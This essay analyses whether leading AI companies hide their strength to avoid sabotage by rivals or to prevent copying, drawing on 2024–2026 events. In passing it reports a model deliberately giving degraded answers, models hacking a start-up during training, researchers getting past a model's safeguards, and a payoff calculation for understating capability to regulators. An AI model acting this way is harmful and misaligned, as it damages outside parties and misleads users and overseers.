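A lawsuit can cost the leading company money, take up its managers' time and make investors nervous. In 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose as a nonprofit. A victory could have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, which would have helped xAI. But Musk was also a founder and early donor of OpenAI, so he may have had a real grievance. A lawsuit can both pursue a grievance and hurt a competitor, and the court's decision on the claim doesn't reveal which the plaintiff intended.

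Rivals can also refuse to supply the leader. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of use. Such a refusal can be sabotage, since it costs the supplier revenue and may slow the customer down, but it can also be a defence against copying. Deliberately poor service would be closer to sabotage than an open refusal, because the customer may rely on it and lose work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models, which proved controversial. Whether this harmed anyone's work depends on whether users could tell that the answers were degraded. A company that rents out computing power and also develops its own models could similarly refuse rivals access to its chips or give them poor service.

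Hiring away a rival's staff usually helps the new employer as well as hurting the old one. When Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in 2025 for a new AI laboratory, it needed researchers regardless of the effect on OpenAI. Hiring becomes sabotage when a company pays extra to weaken its rival. If a researcher's work is worth 10 million to the new employer and it pays 15 million, the extra 5 million makes sense only if weakening the rival is worth at least that much.

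Lobbying can hurt a leader when it produces a rule that applies only above a capability level nobody else has reached. Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. A limit of that kind would slow both the leader and its closest rivals, and might even protect the leader's position.

Attacks on computer systems fit the definition of sabotage best, but an attack by a company's software is not necessarily the company's own act. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a start-up. The hack did damage, but nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to weaken a competitor.

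### Why the government stopped Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, complaints from other companies helped take one of the strongest AI models off the market for about 18 days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. As Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

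According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June after its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

The immediate trigger was therefore a flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic maintains that the flaw did not expose any special ability. In its own tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same.

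The model's strength may still explain why officials acted against it. One official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If so, a weaker model with the same flaw would have stayed on sale. But another source blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company dismissed the problem when it could have avoided the suspension by fixing it or pausing access. It is therefore disputed whether this case shows that demonstrating strong capabilities leads to restrictions.

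The reporting of Fable is also weak evidence of sabotage. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. If an investor owns 15 per cent of a leading company, and a scandal takes 1,000 off that company's value while adding 100 to the value of the investor's own models, the investor loses 150 and gains only 100. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask it about security risks. The other companies have not been named, so outsiders cannot judge what they stood to gain. Reporting only Fable would be more suspicious if they had known of the same flaw in weaker models.

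A suspension costs a strong product more than a weak one, whatever the motives behind it. If one model earns 10 million a day and another earns 2 million, an 18-day suspension costs the first 180 million and the second 36 million. In Ishida's model, sabotage likewise does more damage to stronger contestants, so able employees hide their ability.

### Copying is a different threat

A rival can also catch up by copying. It can train its own model to imitate another model's answers, or it can steal the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

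Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 and a follower's scores 60. Sabotage that lowers the leader's score by 30 points cuts the lead from 40 to 10. Copying that raises the follower's score by 30 points also cuts the lead to 10, but the leader's model still scores 100 and its customers lose nothing. Copying therefore isn't sabotage, although it hurts the leader's relative position just as much.

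Copying may also be a more likely threat than sabotage. A challenger that damages the leader shares the benefit with all the other competitors, but one that copies the leader keeps most of the gain. It also has good reason to copy the strongest model, because it can learn the most from it.

Fear of copying can make a company work less. If rivals soon copy 60 per cent of every advance, an advance of 10 points adds only 4 points to the company's lead. But the company can often protect itself by keeping its methods secret while working as hard as before.

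What a company keeps secret can suggest whether it is more worried about sabotage or copying. Rivals looking for someone to sabotage need to know who is strong, so a company afraid of sabotage has to hide its results. A company afraid of copying can announce its results as long as it hides the methods that imitators need, although the announcement may show them that a line of research is worth pursuing. If a company publishes impressive results but not how it got them, copying is the more likely concern. If it hides the results as well, it is much harder to tell which concern it has.

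### Who needs to know that a company is strong

A company that hides its strength from competitors may also hide it from people whose money and support it needs. Training advanced models requires a great deal of capital, and investors pay more for a company they believe is ahead. For example, a company that needed 50 billion would have to sell 5 per cent of itself at a valuation of 1,000 billion, but only 4 per cent at 1,250 billion. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

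Customers also want the best model, and often can't easily tell which it is. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings based on users' votes between different models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. A company whose public products lead by so little has to publicize that lead if it wants customers to notice.

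Researchers looking for a job like to work with the most capable systems. A company could describe its secret results during interviews, but some candidates would turn down the offer and take the news to a competitor. By announcing the results publicly, the company reaches everyone it might want to hire and doesn't have to trust them to keep a secret.

Companies also want influence over governments. A developer that argues for a general slowdown has to persuade people that AI is advancing quickly, and its own results may be its best evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September 2026. By publishing figures that show fast internal progress, Anthropic can support his argument and also show investors that the company is doing well.

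### What the companies have shown

Anthropic has published a good deal about how much its models speed up its work. It said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the share in March as 1 per cent. Claude also worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research, though it wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

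Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it is publishing these figures because the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI down, and it plans to publish them regularly. A company that wanted to look weaker than it is would be unlikely to volunteer figures suggesting that its research may soon go faster.

Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it published test results for Mythos Preview despite deciding not to release the model to the public. Mythos led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, by R&D World's count. Only selected partners could use the model, for defensive security work. These included Google and Amazon, which develop their own AI models, but competitors without access could also see from the published results how strong it was.

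In October 2026, OpenAI also showed what an unreleased model could do by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had written. Mathematicians could check the results, but competitors couldn't query the model and train their own models on its answers.

The most detailed disclosure came from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

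Opening its records to METR was a fairly convincing way for Anthropic to show strength, because a weaker company would have revealed its weakness by doing the same. The move resembles the costly displays that Denter and colleagues studied, which an untalented newcomer would not copy. It was also risky, since METR was free to draw unwelcome conclusions.

### What they have kept back

Anthropic says it restricts Mythos because criminals could misuse it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems. This safety reason is enough to explain the restriction. Fear of sabotage is unlikely to be another reason, because Anthropic was willing to publish the test results.

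Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, and their developers may show users only a summary of that reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it said its decision to hide the full reasoning took into account user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning. The mention of competitive advantage suggests a concern about copying, because competitors could use the full reasoning to train their own models. Users can still see how good the final answers are.

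METR's report shows the same division between results and methods. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

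Both of his reasons concern what others could learn from Anthropic's methods. If the company had feared becoming a target, it would have had the most reason to remove the finding that it had doubled its pace.

Some of Anthropic's strength remained hidden until METR reported it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

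A company may leave a model unreleased for reasons unrelated to secrecy. A model that finished training in October may still need safety tests in November, or may cost too much to run for customers. Rivals deciding whom to sabotage then have outdated information about who is ahead, whether or not the leader meant to hide its progress.

There is little sign that Anthropic is holding back for fear of sabotage by rivals. Its doubled pace doesn't settle the matter, since it might have gone faster still if sabotage were impossible. But the reluctance it has stated has a different basis. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has called for a way to slow or pause advanced AI development worldwide, and has argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, which is a reason to keep working until others agree to slow down too.

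### When the audience is a regulator

A regulator can also give a strong company a reason to look weaker. It is more like the employer in the ratchet effect, who responds to high output by demanding more, than like a rival competing for customers.

After the suspension of Fable, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release. Under such a rule, a developer whose model is just above that level has a reason to make it look slightly weaker. Suppose an honest report leads to a delay that loses the company 60. With a false report, it loses 300 if the government discovers the truth and nothing otherwise. The company then gains from understating the model's ability only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. Independent evaluators with access to internal data raise that chance.

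A company's own safety rules can also tempt it to play down its progress. Anthropic has committed to certain steps if its research accelerates dramatically, and a company that wants to avoid such extra duties has a reason to interpret evidence of acceleration cautiously. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration already.

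METR has twice criticized Anthropic's public account of this risk. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model. In November, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL).

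The second finding comes closest to showing a leading company playing down its progress, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid restrictions or protect its methods, or it may have misjudged evidence that was hard to interpret. Two of the three internal models finished training in August or later, so some of the clearest evidence may have come too late. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either, and an official Anthropic document had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR reported. A company determined to hide its acceleration from regulators would not have published that estimate.

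The suspension of Fable also gives companies a reason to be open with the government. The source who blamed Anthropic's attitude complained that the company had played down a danger. Since then, Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. If officials will test a model anyway, the developer gains very little by understating its abilities and may lose their trust.

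A rival can still use a regulator to harm the leading AI company. It can report a real flaw in the leader's product and say nothing about the same flaw in other products, or exaggerate the danger of a capability that only the leader has. The regulator, acting in good faith, then does the damage at little expense to the rival, so this is probably the cheapest way to sabotage the leader. A leader that has shown officials how its safeguards work can answer the complaint better than one that has hidden its strength.

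### How well do the models fit AI companies?

Leading AI companies have enough competitors for the choice of whom to sabotage to matter. In March 2026, Stanford HAI placed six developers in the top tier: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI from the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek from China. In Gürtler and Münster's two-round game, a small lead is dangerous only if the leader has at least two rivals, as each of these companies does. But each challenger can also leave the attack to several others.

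Rivals can test an AI company's public models from the day of release, but not the models it uses only internally. A leading company can therefore keep a small lead private for some months without slowing its work, which removes much of the reason for holding back.

Legal forms of sabotage also seem too weak to cancel a large lead. Even if the suspension of Fable had stopped all of Anthropic's research, it would have set the company back by about 18 days, enough to erase a lead of two weeks but not one of three months. The March ratings suggest that leads in public products are small, but they don't show how far apart the companies are internally.

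In most of the contest models where strength is dangerous, whoever comes first takes the whole prize, but AI companies divide a market. Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of it. If the leader fell to second place, it would lose a quarter of its sales rather than everything. A challenger may also gain more by taking customers from a weak company than by attacking the strongest one. Investors and customers also reward visible progress long before anyone has won.

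If AI makes AI research ever faster, the market could come to resemble a contest with a single prize. A leader that starts three months ahead and speeds up to 1.9 times the old pace, while its rival does not speed up, would after a year be ahead by almost 14 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival also sped up, to 1.7 times the old pace, the lead would grow only to between five and six months. In the first case, the leader would have good reason to keep quiet about its progress until rivals could no longer catch it. Those rivals might also include states, which have means of sabotage that a company would not dare to use.
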